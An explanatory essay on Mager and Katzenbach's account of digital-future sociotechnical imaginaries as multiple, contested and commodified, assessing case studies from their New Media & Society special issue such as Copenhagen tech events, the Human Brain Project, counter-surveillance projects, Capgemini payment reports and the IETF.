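# Mager and Katzenbach on imagined digital futures as multiple, contested and commodified

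## What a sociotechnical imaginary is

A sociotechnical imaginary is, roughly, a group's shared picture of a good future that depends on science and technology, and that institutions have begun to act on. Astrid Mager, of the Austrian Academy of Sciences, and Christian Katzenbach, of the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, edited a special issue of *New Media & Society* on such pictures of the digital future. In its opening article, *Future imaginaries in the making and governing of digital technology* (2021), they took up the concept, which was first developed to study nation states, and argued that imaginaries are "multiple, contested, and commodified" and that technology companies increasingly dominate them.

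### Nuclear power in two countries

The concept comes from science and technology studies (STS), a field that treats research and engineering as parts of social and political life. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced it in *Containing the Atom* (2009). They argued that their colleagues had paid little attention to how people outside science promote and receive technology, and so had little theory of technology's relation to political power. The work grew out of a two-year project that was awarded US federal funding in September 2007. The project summary, Harvard STS Program's *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, lists the United States, South Korea and Germany for comparison. The 2009 article compares the first two.

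Jasanoff and Kim first defined sociotechnical imaginaries as "collectively imagined forms of social life and social order" that show in how a nation designs and carries out its own scientific and technological projects. An imaginary in this sense belongs to a country, and it becomes visible when we compare countries working on roughly the same technology.

Nuclear power suited that design because the United States and South Korea had both long linked it with nationhood, but in different ways. The American state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a potentially runaway technology whose dangers it had to contain. In South Korea the dominant imaginary was "atoms for development", in which reactors were a means of building the national economy. Jasanoff and Kim argue that this difference led the two countries to respond very differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl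 and to the anti-nuclear movement.

Much of the persuasive detail is in the footnotes. In 1972 the South Korean president, Park Chung Hee, issued an authoritarian constitution to extend his time in office. Its chapter on the economy included a new article that called for encouraging science and technology to serve economic growth. In 1975 South Korea capped liability for a nuclear accident at 3 billion won, about $6.2 million. The government raised the cap to 50 billion won in 2001, still far below the American total of $10 billion. A poorer country might set a lower cap regardless of what its people imagined, so the figure is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it. In the United States, the Department of Energy had to work on "permanent markers" for a waste site in New Mexico, to keep people in the future from digging into it by mistake.

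When South Korea prepared to supply reactors of its own standard design to North Korea, South Koreans generally approved, including many activists who opposed nuclear power or sympathised with those who did. They expected the plan to ease tension and hardship on the peninsula. People can therefore oppose a technology and still share part of the national future that others attach to it. Jasanoff and Kim left a gap by treating mass media and popular culture as beyond the scope of their article, though they granted that both matter a great deal to how imaginaries take shape.

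### The 2015 definition, part by part

In *Dreamscapes of Modernity*, a 2015 book she edited with Kim, Jasanoff redefined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". These visions rest on shared ideas of how people should live together, which science and technology are supposed to make possible and which in turn favour more science and technology. *Hearts and minds*, a 2024 article on the role of emotion in imaginaries, calls this the standard definition.

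An imaginary must be *collectively held*. According to the Harvard STS Program's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries*, one person's vision is not an imaginary until other people share it and start working to make it real. It is harder to say how many people must share it. The sociologist Mark Carrigan takes up this question in *The voyages of concepts* (2021), a blog post on how the concept has moved into education research. He accepts much of the idea but suspects that its collective character causes more trouble when researchers study something smaller than a whole society. His concern is relevant to digital technology, where the group may be one firm or a few hundred engineers.

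*Institutionally stabilised* means that the vision has lasting support in organisations, budgets, rules and routines. The Korean constitutional article is a clear example. A vision can have this kind of support without being collectively held. *Shaping the future* (Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, 2025), a review of the research on imaginaries, describes a Swedish case that Christiansen and Carton studied. Technologies for removing carbon dioxide from the air had strong backing from technical experts and some policymakers, but the vision failed to catch on in society at large.

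*Publicly performed* means that people present the vision where others can see it, in speeches, strategy papers and product demonstrations, so a private plan does not qualify.

*Desirable* is the most awkward part of the definition, because a future that one group wants may frighten another. In Jasanoff's definition, the holders of an imaginary want the future it describes. Some later researchers have loosened this requirement. *Sociotechnical imaginaries and public communication* (2025), which offers a scheme for coding such visions in public debate, treats desirability as something to measure, so the scheme also covers statements that present a technology's future as undesirable. This is convenient for studying arguments about AI, but it is a different concept from Jasanoff's.

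The largest change in 2015 was that the definition no longer mentioned the nation. Hendriks and colleagues note that the new wording covers companies, social movements and professional societies. The Harvard STS Program gives IBM, Apple, the Gates Foundation and Greenpeace as examples. Jasanoff also allowed that several imaginaries can coexist in one society, in tension or in productive exchange. The concept therefore already covered companies and rival visions six years before Mager and Katzenbach made both central, though nothing in the 2015 wording corresponds to "commodified".

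### Co-production and performativity

Jasanoff built the concept on co-production, her earlier idea that technology and social order shape each other and that people make them together. According to a BSLS review, *Sheila Jasanoff and Sang Hyun Kim, eds, Dreamscapes of Modernity* (2017), she objected that many accounts of technology still separate the material from the social, while much social theory about nations and worldviews neglects science and infrastructure. American officials, for example, regulated nuclear reactors as dangerous objects and at the same time built up the state as the body that citizens should trust to manage danger.

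Many combinations of technology and social order are possible at any moment, but only a few get built, and co-production alone does not explain why those few succeed. The Harvard STS Program's *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project* uses imaginaries to help explain why some visions of scientific and social order gain support at the expense of others. Governments use imagined futures to justify new investment, and technical success then strengthens their claim to be good stewards of the public interest.

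Performativity, a narrower idea, is the power of a statement about the future to help bring that future about by guiding what people decide now. Suppose an industry body announces that all payments will soon be digital. In response, banks close branches and shops stop taking cash, which helps make the forecast come true. *The Promissory Visions of DIYbio*, a study of amateur biology, draws on research that treats expectations as performative in this sense.

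Imaginaries do shape the future, but not reliably. Mager and Katzenbach's call for papers, HIIG's *We are on a mission*, quotes the internet scholar Sally Wyatt: "Sometimes today's imaginary becomes tomorrow's lived reality." In research on digital border control that Hendriks and colleagues discuss, Trauttmansdorff and Felt found that a system that looked abstract and orderly in the laboratory became messy and contested infrastructure in practice. To show that a vision was performative, a researcher needs evidence of decisions it changed, not just the text of the vision.

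### Telling an imaginary from its neighbours

Several older concepts resemble the sociotechnical imaginary. A *frame* is a way of defining a particular problem, such as treating traffic deaths as a matter of driver error. The Harvard STS Program describes imaginaries as less explicit, less tied to a single issue and less goal-directed than frames. A *metaphor* is a figure of speech. Calling the internet a highway suggests that someone should build it, police it and perhaps charge a toll. According to HIIG, Wyatt argues that people use such metaphors to influence policy as well as to describe. A metaphor can bring an imaginary into a debate, but it does not by itself provide funding or staff.

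An *expectation* is a more specific claim about what a technology will be able to do. People who make such claims often want something soon, usually money or allies. Hendriks and colleagues illustrate the difference with Meyer's study of "Industry 4.0", the German programme for connecting factories digitally. Industry associations used expectations to explain to member firms what they needed Industry 4.0 for and to help them justify particular purchases. The imaginary was the larger vision of Germany's industrial future and social progress that made the purchases seem to belong together.

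The concept hardest to distinguish from a sociotechnical imaginary is the *vanguard vision*. Stephen Hilgartner coined the term for the futures that "relatively small collectives" deliberately work towards before a wider public, such as the nation, has accepted them. Such a vision may or may not become an imaginary. *How Neurotech Start-Ups Envision Ethical Futures* applies the term to young companies that sell brain devices directly to consumers. Their founders combined revolutionary promises with careful admissions of some ethical risks, which the study interprets as part of a struggle to make their vision plausible to outsiders.

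*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), an analysis of two essays on artificial general intelligence, does not keep to Hilgartner's condition. It describes a vanguard vision as the authoritative projection of a future by those closest to the technology. This emphasizes who is speaking rather than whether anyone else has accepted the vision, as Hilgartner does. A study of two essays cannot establish that acceptance, because it depends on the audience.

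Mager and Katzenbach make their own distinction between imaginaries and "ephemeral visions and partisan ideas". For them, a vision counts as an imaginary only if it resonates within a group, attracts resources and enters into practice. None of these conditions has a numerical threshold, so researchers have to judge how far a vision meets them. The test is still more useful than the definition alone, because each condition requires a different kind of evidence.

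A company slogan is a good test of the definition. Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, invited people to imagine everyone getting around "easily and safely, without tired, drunk or distracted driving". The slogan resonates because almost anyone would like safer roads, though people can want fewer crashes without wanting driverless cars. Alphabet supplied the resources. Whether the vision has been adopted in practice depends on the date. When Mager and Katzenbach quoted the slogan in early 2018, Waymo had not yet opened a commercial service; it now carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities. Forlano's research on driverless cities, which Hendriks and colleagues cite, points to a more public kind of adoption, in which whole neighbourhoods are set aside as test beds.

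The slogan is one public performance of a larger vision of driverless mobility. Like any single sentence, it does not qualify as a sociotechnical imaginary on its own. The larger vision can reasonably be called one, at least where cities and regulators have accommodated it. Elsewhere it may still be a vanguard vision.

### How far the concept has spread

Hendriks and colleagues searched for everything that cited the 2009 article or the 2015 book up to 10 December 2021 and found 1,823 publications. They dropped theses, book chapters, conference papers and anything not in English, then screened titles, abstracts and keywords, which left 612 articles. Half of these, 306, made real use of the concept. They appeared in 150 journals, 105 of which had published only one such article. Energy was the most common subject, and nuclear power the most studied energy source, but the reviewers also found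 a cluster of work on data, AI, digitalisation and the internet.

They warn that when a concept spreads to a new field, scholars may apply it over and over, often at the expense of deeper analysis, and risk cutting it off from the theory behind it. Most of the other half of the 612 articles had other concepts at their core, so that half is not evidence of this. It is more worrying that fewer than ten of the 306 studies examined historical imaginaries. Imaginaries take time to stabilise, and a literature mostly about the 2000s and 2010s makes it hard to tell a stable imaginary from a fashionable one.

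Mager and Katzenbach's introduction is not among the 306, although the list includes Mager's 2016 article on search engines, Katzenbach's 2021 article with Jascha Bareis on national AI strategies, and five of the nine contributions to the special issue. The reviewers probably left it out because they excluded introductions to special issues that summarise the concept without adding new conceptual insight or empirical work. They do not explain individual exclusions, so this is a guess. If it is right, the two reviewers did not think the introduction had advanced the concept, which is what Mager and Katzenbach set out to do. Others have found it useful. *Digital Futures in an Ageing Society*, a 2026 study of Swedish eldercare, cites it for the point that imaginaries are multiple and contested as well as shared.

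### From a Berlin workshop to a journal issue

The project began with a one-day workshop at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) on 27 April 2018, with Wyatt as keynote speaker. HIIG's call for abstracts, *We are on a mission*, took its title from the slogan of the software platform Blockchain, which said it was on a mission to build a fairer financial future. Mager and Katzenbach's three opening examples are the slogans of two companies, Blockchain and Waymo, and a European Commission statement that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, would strengthen citizens' rights and simplify the rules for business.

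The call for the special issue followed, with abstracts due in August 2018 and full papers in February 2019. HIIG expected to send 10 to 12 papers to review and to publish the issue in early 2020, but it came out in 2021. Mager and Katzenbach had asked contributors what happens when future scenarios "are contested and digital promises become contradictory", but had not asked about commodification. Unsurprisingly, the papers they chose found that imagined futures were contested.

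In *We Are on a Mission*, Mager and Katzenbach (2021) kept the workshop's title for the whole issue and ordered its nine contributions by scale. Among the contributors, Joachim Haupt writes about Mark Zuckerberg's picture of a better world, Michael Hockenhull and Marisa Leavitt Cohn about the Danish tech scene, Tara Mahfoud about the European Human Brain Project, and Niels ten Oever about the architecture of the internet.

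## Multiple and contested: rival visions of the digital future

A society can hold several visions of its digital future without anyone fighting over them, and people can fight bitterly over how to carry out a single vision. The special issue contains cases of both, so the claim that digital futures are multiple and the claim that they are contested need separate evidence.

### What the two claims assert

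The argument that digital futures are multiple starts from Jasanoff and Kim's 2009 study, which gave each country one dominant imaginary, containment for the United States and development for South Korea. The visions of the people who shape digital technology do not divide so neatly by country. The European Commission, a national government, a software firm and a network of activists may each act on their own vision, often in the same place and about the same product. If several of these visions qualify as imaginaries, one country contains several. Mager and Katzenbach conclude that the single national imaginary is the exception.

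Mager's 2017 study of search engine policy supports this. She analysed EU policy documents and Austrian media coverage between 2012 and 2015, while the EU was negotiating its data protection reform. In the EU documents, she found an emerging European imaginary of search engines, in which Europe would bring the technology under its control and define itself by doing so. Austria brought its own history to the reform, including a long record of data protection and a habit of restraint towards new technology. Mager argues that such national peculiarities help both to build and to undo a European identity.

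Her study shows two visions shaping one law, which is enough to rule out the idea that a technology has only one imaginary in any one place. But both visions still belong to political territories, so a defender of the 2009 approach could reply that Austria has one imaginary and the EU another, and that the method needs only an extra level.

For visions of the digital future to be contested as well as multiple, their holders must want things that cannot all happen, or at least need the same money, laws or public attention. Some holders also have more resources than others, so the vision that prevails does so partly because of power and could have lost.

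Jasanoff had conceded much of this by 2015, when she accepted that imaginaries can coexist and that legislatures, courts and the media often raise some imagined futures above others. Mager and Katzenbach mainly add the claim that rivalry between imagined futures is normal for digital technology. Nine contributions to one journal issue cannot establish that, especially since the editors had asked for papers about contested futures and nobody sampled technologies or countries to count how often such rivalry occurs.

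Case studies are more informative when they come from places where we would expect a single vision, as two of the contributions do to some extent. One is set in Denmark, a small state that the United Nations ranked as the world's most digitalised in 2018. The other follows a research project with one main sponsor and one official goal.

### Stabilised and disputed at once

A vision can be both institutionally stabilised and contested, because institutions can go on paying for it even when many people reject it. The budgets, statutes and staff that support it can remain in place while people argue.

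Challengers such as activists with little money and no legal backing may hold a vision that fails Mager and Katzenbach's own test, which requires resources and adoption in practice as well as resonance. In that case, a country could still have only one full imaginary even though that imaginary is contested, and evidence of the contest would not show that there are multiple imaginaries.

Some scholars use a looser definition of an imaginary. *Peripheral Visions of Alternative Futures*, which introduces a special issue of the journal *Feminist Encounters*, uses "techno-imaginaries" for visions that need no institutional stabilisation and that people may hold only in specific milieus. The broader term is meant to include feminist ideas about technology that never won funding. But it also makes multiplicity almost trivially true, since any large society has small groups with their own ideas about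 technology.

### Many visions and little quarrel in Copenhagen

Hockenhull and Cohn (2021), in *Hot air & corporate sociotechnical imaginaries*, drew on more than 30 technology events in the Copenhagen area over a year in 2017 and 2018. Ministries, municipalities, unions, lobby groups, universities and companies hosted the events. The researchers coded their notes and other material by event type, topic and the imaginaries presented, and found it hard to isolate any single imaginary. Speakers on the data revolution would move on to self-driving cars and smart cities, and speakers on smart cities would bring up the data revolution.

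They call the result multiple and overlapping but do not try to separate the parts, so it supports "multiple" less than it appears to. Imaginaries cannot be counted unless we can tell where one ends and the next begins, and "one broad imaginary with many themes" describes the events about as well.

Surprisingly, Hockenhull and Cohn report that the visions they encountered in Copenhagen were nearly identical to those other researchers had already described, such as data as the new oil. This looks like the reverse of the nuclear comparison, because many themes appeared in one place and much the same themes appeared abroad. Some of the similarity may come from their method, since they relied on existing research to describe the imaginaries.

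They mainly ask why people keep attending events they dismiss as hype. They propose the term "hot air" for talk that is empty but still has effects, as hot air lifts a balloon. Speakers began by making the audience feel chosen. The chairman of the Danish engineers' association, for example, told members they were "the heroes of IT". Speakers then presented history, usually as a rising line. One said of Amazon's growth, "This isn't a curve, this is evidence." Another showed an old *Forbes* cover that hailed Nokia as king of the mobile phone, and left the audience to draw the moral.

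In one example, Copenhagen had improved the routes of its street sweepers with an algorithm originally written to plan pub crawls. In another, a company with pneumatic rat traps discovered that it could sell the city data from the traps to help monitor water levels in the sewers.

Speakers knew that this material lost its effect with repetition. A government minister retold the story of how the retailer Target had inferred a customer's pregnancy from her shopping, but first admitted that it was old and well known. An editor from *The Economist* listed the clichés of every talk on AI, promised "ideas" instead, and then used two examples that the researchers had already heard elsewhere. Longer case studies gave audiences more substance. In one, a woman from a utility company described its trial and error and what it still did badly. But her case had become hype too by the time of a later, bigger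 conference, where she closed with a slide titled "The Future" that showed children in safety vests above plans for drones and robots.

Hockenhull and Cohn argue that grumbling about buzzwords helps the visions spread, because it lets people discard the parts they find silly and take the rest back to work. This complicates Mager and Katzenbach's description of digital futures as contested, since the events Hockenhull and Cohn describe contain plenty of criticism but hardly any rival futures. The claim about what people take back to work is the least secure part of the argument. Hockenhull and Cohn watched the talks but did not follow attendees back to their offices, and they state the point about local adoption conditionally.

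Another Danish ethnography, *Fibreglass and steel*, observed promotional events for AI and worked with small and medium-sized firms on pilot projects. It found that the phrase "AI creates value" could mean benefit to society, revenue or cost savings. People who would disagree about which of these is important can all use the phrase, which may be one reason there is so little open dispute at the events.

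### A quarrel inside one project

Neuroscientists were openly disputing the Human Brain Project within a year of its launch. The European Commission started it in October 2013 to build computing infrastructure for large-scale models and simulations of the brain. Nautilus' *The Big Problem With Big Science Ventures* describes it as a ten-year, billion-euro project and traces it to the neuroscientist Henry Markram's attempt, begun in 2005, to simulate the human brain on a supercomputer. In July 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists, including Nobel Prize winners, signed an open letter that questioned the project's science. A mediation committee later called for a total overhaul of its scientific goals.

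Mahfoud (2021), in *Visions of Unification and Integration*, had already begun fieldwork when the letter appeared. Between February 2014 and January 2017 she worked in France, Germany, Britain and the project's Swiss headquarters, and drew on more than 40 interviews with scientists, engineers and administrators. She found that the argument over how to build brain models became tied to an argument over how to govern the scientists. Both arguments drew on visions of Europe as either a unified whole or a plurality that should be preserved.

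This case supports both claims more firmly than Copenhagen supports either. Two incompatible visions existed within a single flagship project whose official plan left room for only one. *A research infrastructure almost no one wanted*, a separate study, also describes opposition to the project's scientific direction from inside and outside the project. The link to European politics is more interpretive. Mahfoud shows that tensions in the science mirrored tensions over European unity, but not that anyone's view of the EU changed how they wanted to model neurons.

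The opposition did have an effect. Science|Business' *Rethink for Human Brain Project as it enters the final phase* reported that the project had added an approach that starts from what the brain does and works down to its parts. Goebel, one of the scientists involved, called this "a big change in the philosophy of the HBP", though he also thought that combining approaches had brought the project closer to its original objective. When the project ended in 2023, nobody had built the unified model. Mahfoud sets out to explain why in a later book, *A Brain for Europe*. *The coming decade of digital brain research* credits the project with foundations for comparing data and models of many different kinds, which seems closer to the plural Europe than the unified one.

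The case is less useful as evidence of a struggle between unequal parties, because the signatories were established scientists who had access to journalists and officials and could make a public funder listen.

### Counter-imaginaries on a small budget

Civil society groups that resist digital surveillance have far fewer resources. In *Bodies not templates*, Kazansky and Milan (2021) call these groups' visions counter-imaginaries. Kazansky (2021) writes in *What harms may come?*, a doctoral thesis that includes the article, that Kazansky first developed the idea and Milan grounded it more firmly in research on imaginaries. Kazansky and Milan contrast three open source projects with the dominant vision, which promises innovation and social benefit and treats surveillance as inevitable. They studied the projects through interviews, technical documents, a focus group and observation at six sites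 across Europe between 2016 and 2019.

Qubes is an operating system that the computer scientist Joanna Rutkowska began developing in 2009. It divides a computer into separate virtual machines, so that an intruder who breaks into one does not gain access to the others. Kazansky and Milan call its counter-imaginary *compartmentalisation*. To use Qubes well, people must first work out who might attack them and how, then divide their digital lives accordingly. Participants at one workshop did this with paper and markers. Some enjoyed it and wanted ever more safe spaces, while others could not see how to divide themselves up. The idea was familiar to one activist, who had learned to keep her personal and professional identities apart after crackdowns and beatings in her country.

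Dowse, from the Amsterdam foundation Dyne, runs on a cheap microcomputer and shows people which devices in their home are sending data. A light and a noise warn of unusual traffic. Its counter-imaginary is *awareness*, and its developers want neighbours to help one another when the light goes red. Few people had adopted it when Kazansky and Milan wrote.

CV Dazzle is a set of face-paint designs that the artist Adam Harvey released in 2010 to defeat one face detection algorithm. It expresses a counter-imaginary of *obfuscation*. At a digital rights conference, a workshop leader painted bolder and bolder black streaks on a volunteer's face, but the software kept detecting it. The software failed only when thick hair covered more than half of the face, and the room cheered. The leader wanted people to talk about the technology and did not expect anyone to go out like that.

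These projects are good evidence that people contest the dominant vision, and with very unequal resources. It is doubtful that they add to the number of imaginaries. Kazansky and Milan call Qubes a "stabilised" response, but they explain in a footnote that the problem and its technical fixes have stabilised while the counter-imaginary keeps changing. Qubes has a small paid team and a regular community, so it might pass Mager and Katzenbach's test within that community. Dowse was little more than a working prototype, and the activists used CV Dazzle to start a conversation.

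The visions themselves are a further problem. Compartmentalisation assumes attacks will come and tries to limit the damage, so it offers protection more than a future anyone longs for. One Qubes user thought digital security was achievable but called the fight for commercial privacy "a fight against windmills". Kazansky and Milan acknowledge that all three projects leave much of the work to individuals, who need considerable technical skill and patience.

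*Civil society and the (im)possibilities of algorithmic contestation in migration governance* examined organisations in Sweden and Norway and found that their capacity to challenge automated systems was limited, uneven and fragmented. It attributes this to a mismatch of resources, expertise and focus, not to a lack of concern. Digital rights groups had the technical competence but tended to present surveillance as something that affects everybody, an approach that favours technically skilled users over the migrants most at risk. Describing the dispute as a simple contest between companies and civil society therefore overlooks inequalities within civil society.

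The Qubes user who spoke of windmills thought that real change would come from "organizing a fight in the streets". Something similar happened in Britain in 2020, when pupils protested against grades that the exam regulator, Ofqual, had produced with an algorithm during the pandemic. Benjamin, in *#FuckTheAlgorithm*, treats the protesters' chant as an imaginary of resistance and the protest as a turning point in how people imagined algorithms. The government abandoned the algorithm's grades within days, so the pupils won at least that decision, despite having far less power than the state. However, their chant rejected the algorithm without suggesting what should replace it.

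### Why alternatives fail to appear

Neuroscientists and software activists already had rival visions of the digital future, but ordinary users may not. Over three years, researchers, artists and activists ran eight public experiments in five countries to get people thinking critically about digital futures. In *The Limits of the Imaginary*, Markham (2021) reports that participants did think harder about how platforms operate as soon as they got past the smooth surface of an interface, but they did not imagine alternatives.

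*Experimenting With Algorithms and Memory-Making* (Markham and Pereira, 2019) describes one installation from the Museum of Random Memory, a series of arts-based public workshops and interventions. The installation, shown at an exhibition in Aarhus, used algorithmic processes to present one woman's memory on video in three very different ways. It was meant to make people question the everyday assumption that a digital archive will keep whatever they need to make sense of it later.

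Markham explains the missing alternatives through *discursive closure*, the shutting down of debate by making existing arrangements seem natural, neutral or inevitable. This happens in everyday talk, without a censor. Suppose someone objects that a phone app tracks her movements, and a friend answers that this is just how apps work, that the software only processes information, or that nobody can stop progress. Each reply ends the conversation without anyone having to defend the tracking, which the friend may dislike as much as she does.

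The rising curves in Copenhagen have a similar effect. Hockenhull and Cohn observe that such histories suggest events could not have gone otherwise. The two studies involved different people and neither includes evidence of a path from one group to the other, so they don't show that industry events supply the sense of inevitability that Markham's participants brought with them.

Markham's result casts doubt on both claims. Organised groups may hold many visions of the digital future while everyone else holds nearly the same one, and people can criticise a vision without contesting it in practice. Beer (2023), in *(Dreaming of) Super Cognizers and the Stretching of the Known*, reads her as finding strong and persistent frames that hold certain visions in place. A milder reading is that the organisers set out to build critical awareness and succeeded. Participants who proposed nothing new at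 a public event might have proposed something with more time or a different task, so the experiments show how far criticism alone gets people more than they show what people are able to imagine.

Sally Wyatt's contribution on metaphors in critical internet and digital media studies suggests where alternatives might begin. She argues that metaphors are more flexible than imaginaries and can express fears as well as hopes. For example, "data is the new oil" suggests wealth at a Danish business conference, but a critic can accept the comparison and use it to talk about spills.

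The developers of Dowse had reached a similar view in practice. They removed military words such as "firewall", "shield" and "guardian" from their documentation and named the device after dowsing, the search for water with a rod. They reasoned that people could not experience networks differently unless they could imagine a peaceful experience of them. A new metaphor costs almost nothing, so it is one of the few tools a poor challenger can use as easily as a rich incumbent, although the incumbent can repeat its own metaphors far more often.

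Wyatt's point therefore helps to explain how people contest imaginaries, but it also shows a limit of the concept. Much of the opposition in these studies comes from fear of surveillance, exposure or a bad grade, and fear alone is not a vision of a desirable future, which Jasanoff's definition requires. Kazansky and Milan avoid this problem by counting fears as part of an imaginary. Under Jasanoff's stricter definition, much of the contest takes place outside imaginaries.

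## Commodified: companies as authors of the future, including AI's

The third claim is about companies. Mager and Katzenbach call digital imaginaries "commodified", and the word is ambiguous.

### Three possible meanings

Calling a vision of the future "commodified" could mean that companies write it, as when a chief executive publishes an essay about the coming century. It could also mean that the vision helps to sell something else, as Waymo's slogan about safer roads helps to sell rides, or that people buy and sell the vision itself, which is what the word ordinarily suggests.

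Visions of the future are sometimes bought and sold. HIIG's *Book of Abstracts* (2018) for the Berlin workshop includes Wendland and Wadephul's work on blockchain projects. One of these was Dentacoin, a dentistry platform and cryptocurrency whose white paper promised it "the power to change the world for the better". Anyone who bought the coin before dentists had much use for it was paying mostly for the future described in the white paper.

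Mager and Katzenbach argue for the first meaning and assume much of the second. They claim that technology companies increasingly dominate imaginaries, and produce and spread them in line with their commercial interests. They do not argue that anyone trades imaginaries. "Corporate" would have been a plainer word, but it would not have conveyed that business interests shape what the visions contain.

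The first two meanings need different evidence. To show that companies write a vision, a researcher has to trace where it came from and who took it up, but to show that the vision sells something, they have to find a buyer or investor whose decision it affected.

### Visions that sell something else

In a public letter about building a "global community", Zuckerberg (2017) described history as the story of people coming together in ever greater numbers, "from tribes to cities to nations". At each step, people built what he called social infrastructure, such as communities, media and governments. He argued that the next step was global, because no nation could end terrorism, fight climate change or prevent pandemics alone, and that Facebook stood for taking that step. He thus flattered Facebook, a business that makes its money from advertising, by placing it in the same progression as the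 city and the nation state.

In his contribution to the special issue, Joachim Haupt uses discourse analysis, the close study of how language builds a picture of the world, to reconstruct the better world that Zuckerberg's public statements describe and that Facebook would help to bring about. *Making the world more open and connected* (2018) had already followed Zuckerberg's public language over time, including how his definitions of Facebook and its users changed. Facebook may have been adjusting its ideals to its business, or Zuckerberg may have changed his mind. His public statements cannot settle which, but they do show that a company's leader was writing about the future of society as well as about a product, which is all that the first meaning of "commodified" requires.

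Augmented reality is a better case of the second meaning. The technology lays digital images over a person's view of their surroundings. At first its promoters had little to sell and few customers, so they had to sell the industry to its backers by talking about the future. Liao and Iliadis (2021), in *A future so close*, compared ten years of such talk, using their own material from years of participant observation at industry conferences and FABRIC, a digital archive of media about wearable technology. They found that the early, exaggerated futures helped to build a community, motivate investors and set priorities for companies.

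Authorship is harder to assign for augmented reality because no single company created its imagined future. Liao and Iliadis describe streams of talk that shaped the conferences, which in turn shaped collective expectations. The imagined futures also changed as the technology developed, so they look more like expectations than a settled imaginary.

Consultants wrote the visions in the third case. In *Unlocking the payment experience*, Mützel (2021) coded by hand the eleven annual reports on world payments that the consultancy Capgemini published between 2008 and 2018. Until about 2012 the consultants mostly feared that telephone and internet companies would take business from banks. Then they noticed that the newcomers still relied on bank accounts and card networks. From 2016 they were enthusiastic, and told banks to behave more like technology platforms.

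Mützel finds three imaginaries in these reports. The first is that banks will make money from data about what customers buy. The second is that digital payments will keep growing, which the consultants illustrated with steeply rising curves like those on the slides in Copenhagen. The third is the "payment experience", in which paying becomes so smooth that customers hardly notice it. Mützel argues that these imaginaries helped push banks towards becoming payment platforms and brought about a "re-personalization of money". Unlike a banknote, which carries no information about its owner, a payment by phone adds to a profile that companies can use to target offers or judge whether someone deserves credit.

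The dates of the reports partly count against the argument. In 2010 the consultants advised banks to find partners and avoid major investment. They became enthusiastic after Apple had launched Apple Pay and the Chinese service Alipay had gained 190 million users, so they may have been describing a change already under way as much as causing it. They were also sometimes cautious, warning banks in 2014 that predictions of rapid growth might rest on the unproven potential of contactless payment. Mützel studied what consultants told banks, not how banks made decisions, so the consultants' influence is plausible but not demonstrated.

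Capgemini is also the closest the four contributions come to an example of a company selling visions of the future. It makes its reports public, but it makes its money by advising companies on how to prepare for futures like the ones it describes.

Such visions have also reached governments. *The platformisation of digital payments* (2022), an analysis of official EU documents, found that imaginaries about technology entered policymaking through a particular image of the consumer. Officials could then justify measures that opened payments to platforms by saying that this consumer wanted them.

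### An engineers' ideal in a commercial network

University researchers and government contractors, not companies, developed the internet's founding vision while the internet was still a research network. In *This is not how we imagined it*, ten Oever (2021) studied what had become of that vision at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Between 2014 and 2018 he attended eleven IETF meetings, interviewed 25 of its leaders and authors, and analysed its mailing lists and documents. He also held leadership positions there and calls himself an activist, engineer and researcher, so he had unusually good access and a stake in the outcome.

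The engineers he interviewed repeatedly cited three principles that together describe a network of equals. Under the end-to-end principle, the devices at the edges do the complex processing and the network only carries data between them. Permissionless innovation means that nobody needs approval to introduce a new protocol, a set of rules by which computers exchange data. Tim Berners-Lee, for instance, launched the web without asking permission. Openness means that any point on the network can reach any other and anyone can add a computer.

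The network moved away from this ideal after the US government gave up direct control in the early 1990s. Addresses were running out, so engineers introduced a stopgap that let many computers share one. Operators also installed firewalls to block connections that a user's computer had not requested. Both steps were reasonable, but a device behind such equipment cannot normally act as a server, because nobody outside can start a connection to it. Many smartphones have more processing power than the early web servers but can still only act as clients.

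The equipment in the middle also tended to reject any traffic it did not recognise, which made new protocols very hard to introduce. One of them, SCTP, could move more data faster than its predecessors. It worked in the laboratory and on private networks but failed on the public internet. In 2012 Google began developing QUIC, a protocol with a similar function. Google ran both the servers and the Chrome browser, so it could test them together. A network operator that blocked QUIC would also have annoyed users of Google's search and email. By January 2018 QUIC carried between 2.1% and 9.1% of internet traffic.

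Ten Oever concludes that it took a corporation of Google's size to restore even part of the old freedom. The engineers still profess the original ideal, which he says now serves as a "cover" for the concentration of power over communication. The IETF stated on its website that it tried to avoid business questions, while the market for network equipment was worth about $44 billion.

This contribution has the best evidence of the four because it connects a vision to particular machines and to what people could do with them. But a technical difference slightly weakens its comparison of the two protocols. QUIC runs inside UDP, an older protocol that the equipment already let through, whereas SCTP in its standard form does not run inside UDP. Google's engineers had found a technical way around the obstacle, so market power explains only part of their success.

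The idea of a "cover" is less well supported. Ten Oever himself reports that his interviewees openly recognised how concentrated the internet had become, so the ideal hid little from them. It may hide more from legislators. He suggests that it has helped keep the internet's architecture out of debates about regulation, but he does not test this.

The case also fits the word "commodified" awkwardly, since companies inherited this imaginary and did not write it. In an early version of the paper, in the HIIG abstracts, ten Oever and Milan proposed a renewed imaginary based on human rights and wanted academics to return to designing the internet. The published article puts more weight on money and discusses what incentives would make standards bodies take users' equality seriously. That emphasis seems right, because SCTP fit the founding vision, yet its developers spent almost a decade failing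 to get it past firewalls.

### From imagining the future to governing it

In their conclusion, Mager and Katzenbach argue that technology companies are taking over the power to imagine a future society, which Jasanoff and Kim had first looked for in the state. They add that parliaments and agencies do only part of the work of governing digital technology, and that the rest happens while people make it. An engineer who decides which connections a firewall lets through, or a designer who chooses an app's default setting, determines what millions of people can do, often before any legislator has considered the matter.

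If the same companies imagine the future and build it, they acquire some of the power that public institutions used to have. According to Mager and Katzenbach, companies partly absorb the state's ability to govern, through "their rhetoric, technologies, and business models". This creates a problem of democratic legitimacy, because these companies make decisions with public consequences, but citizens did not elect them and cannot vote them out.

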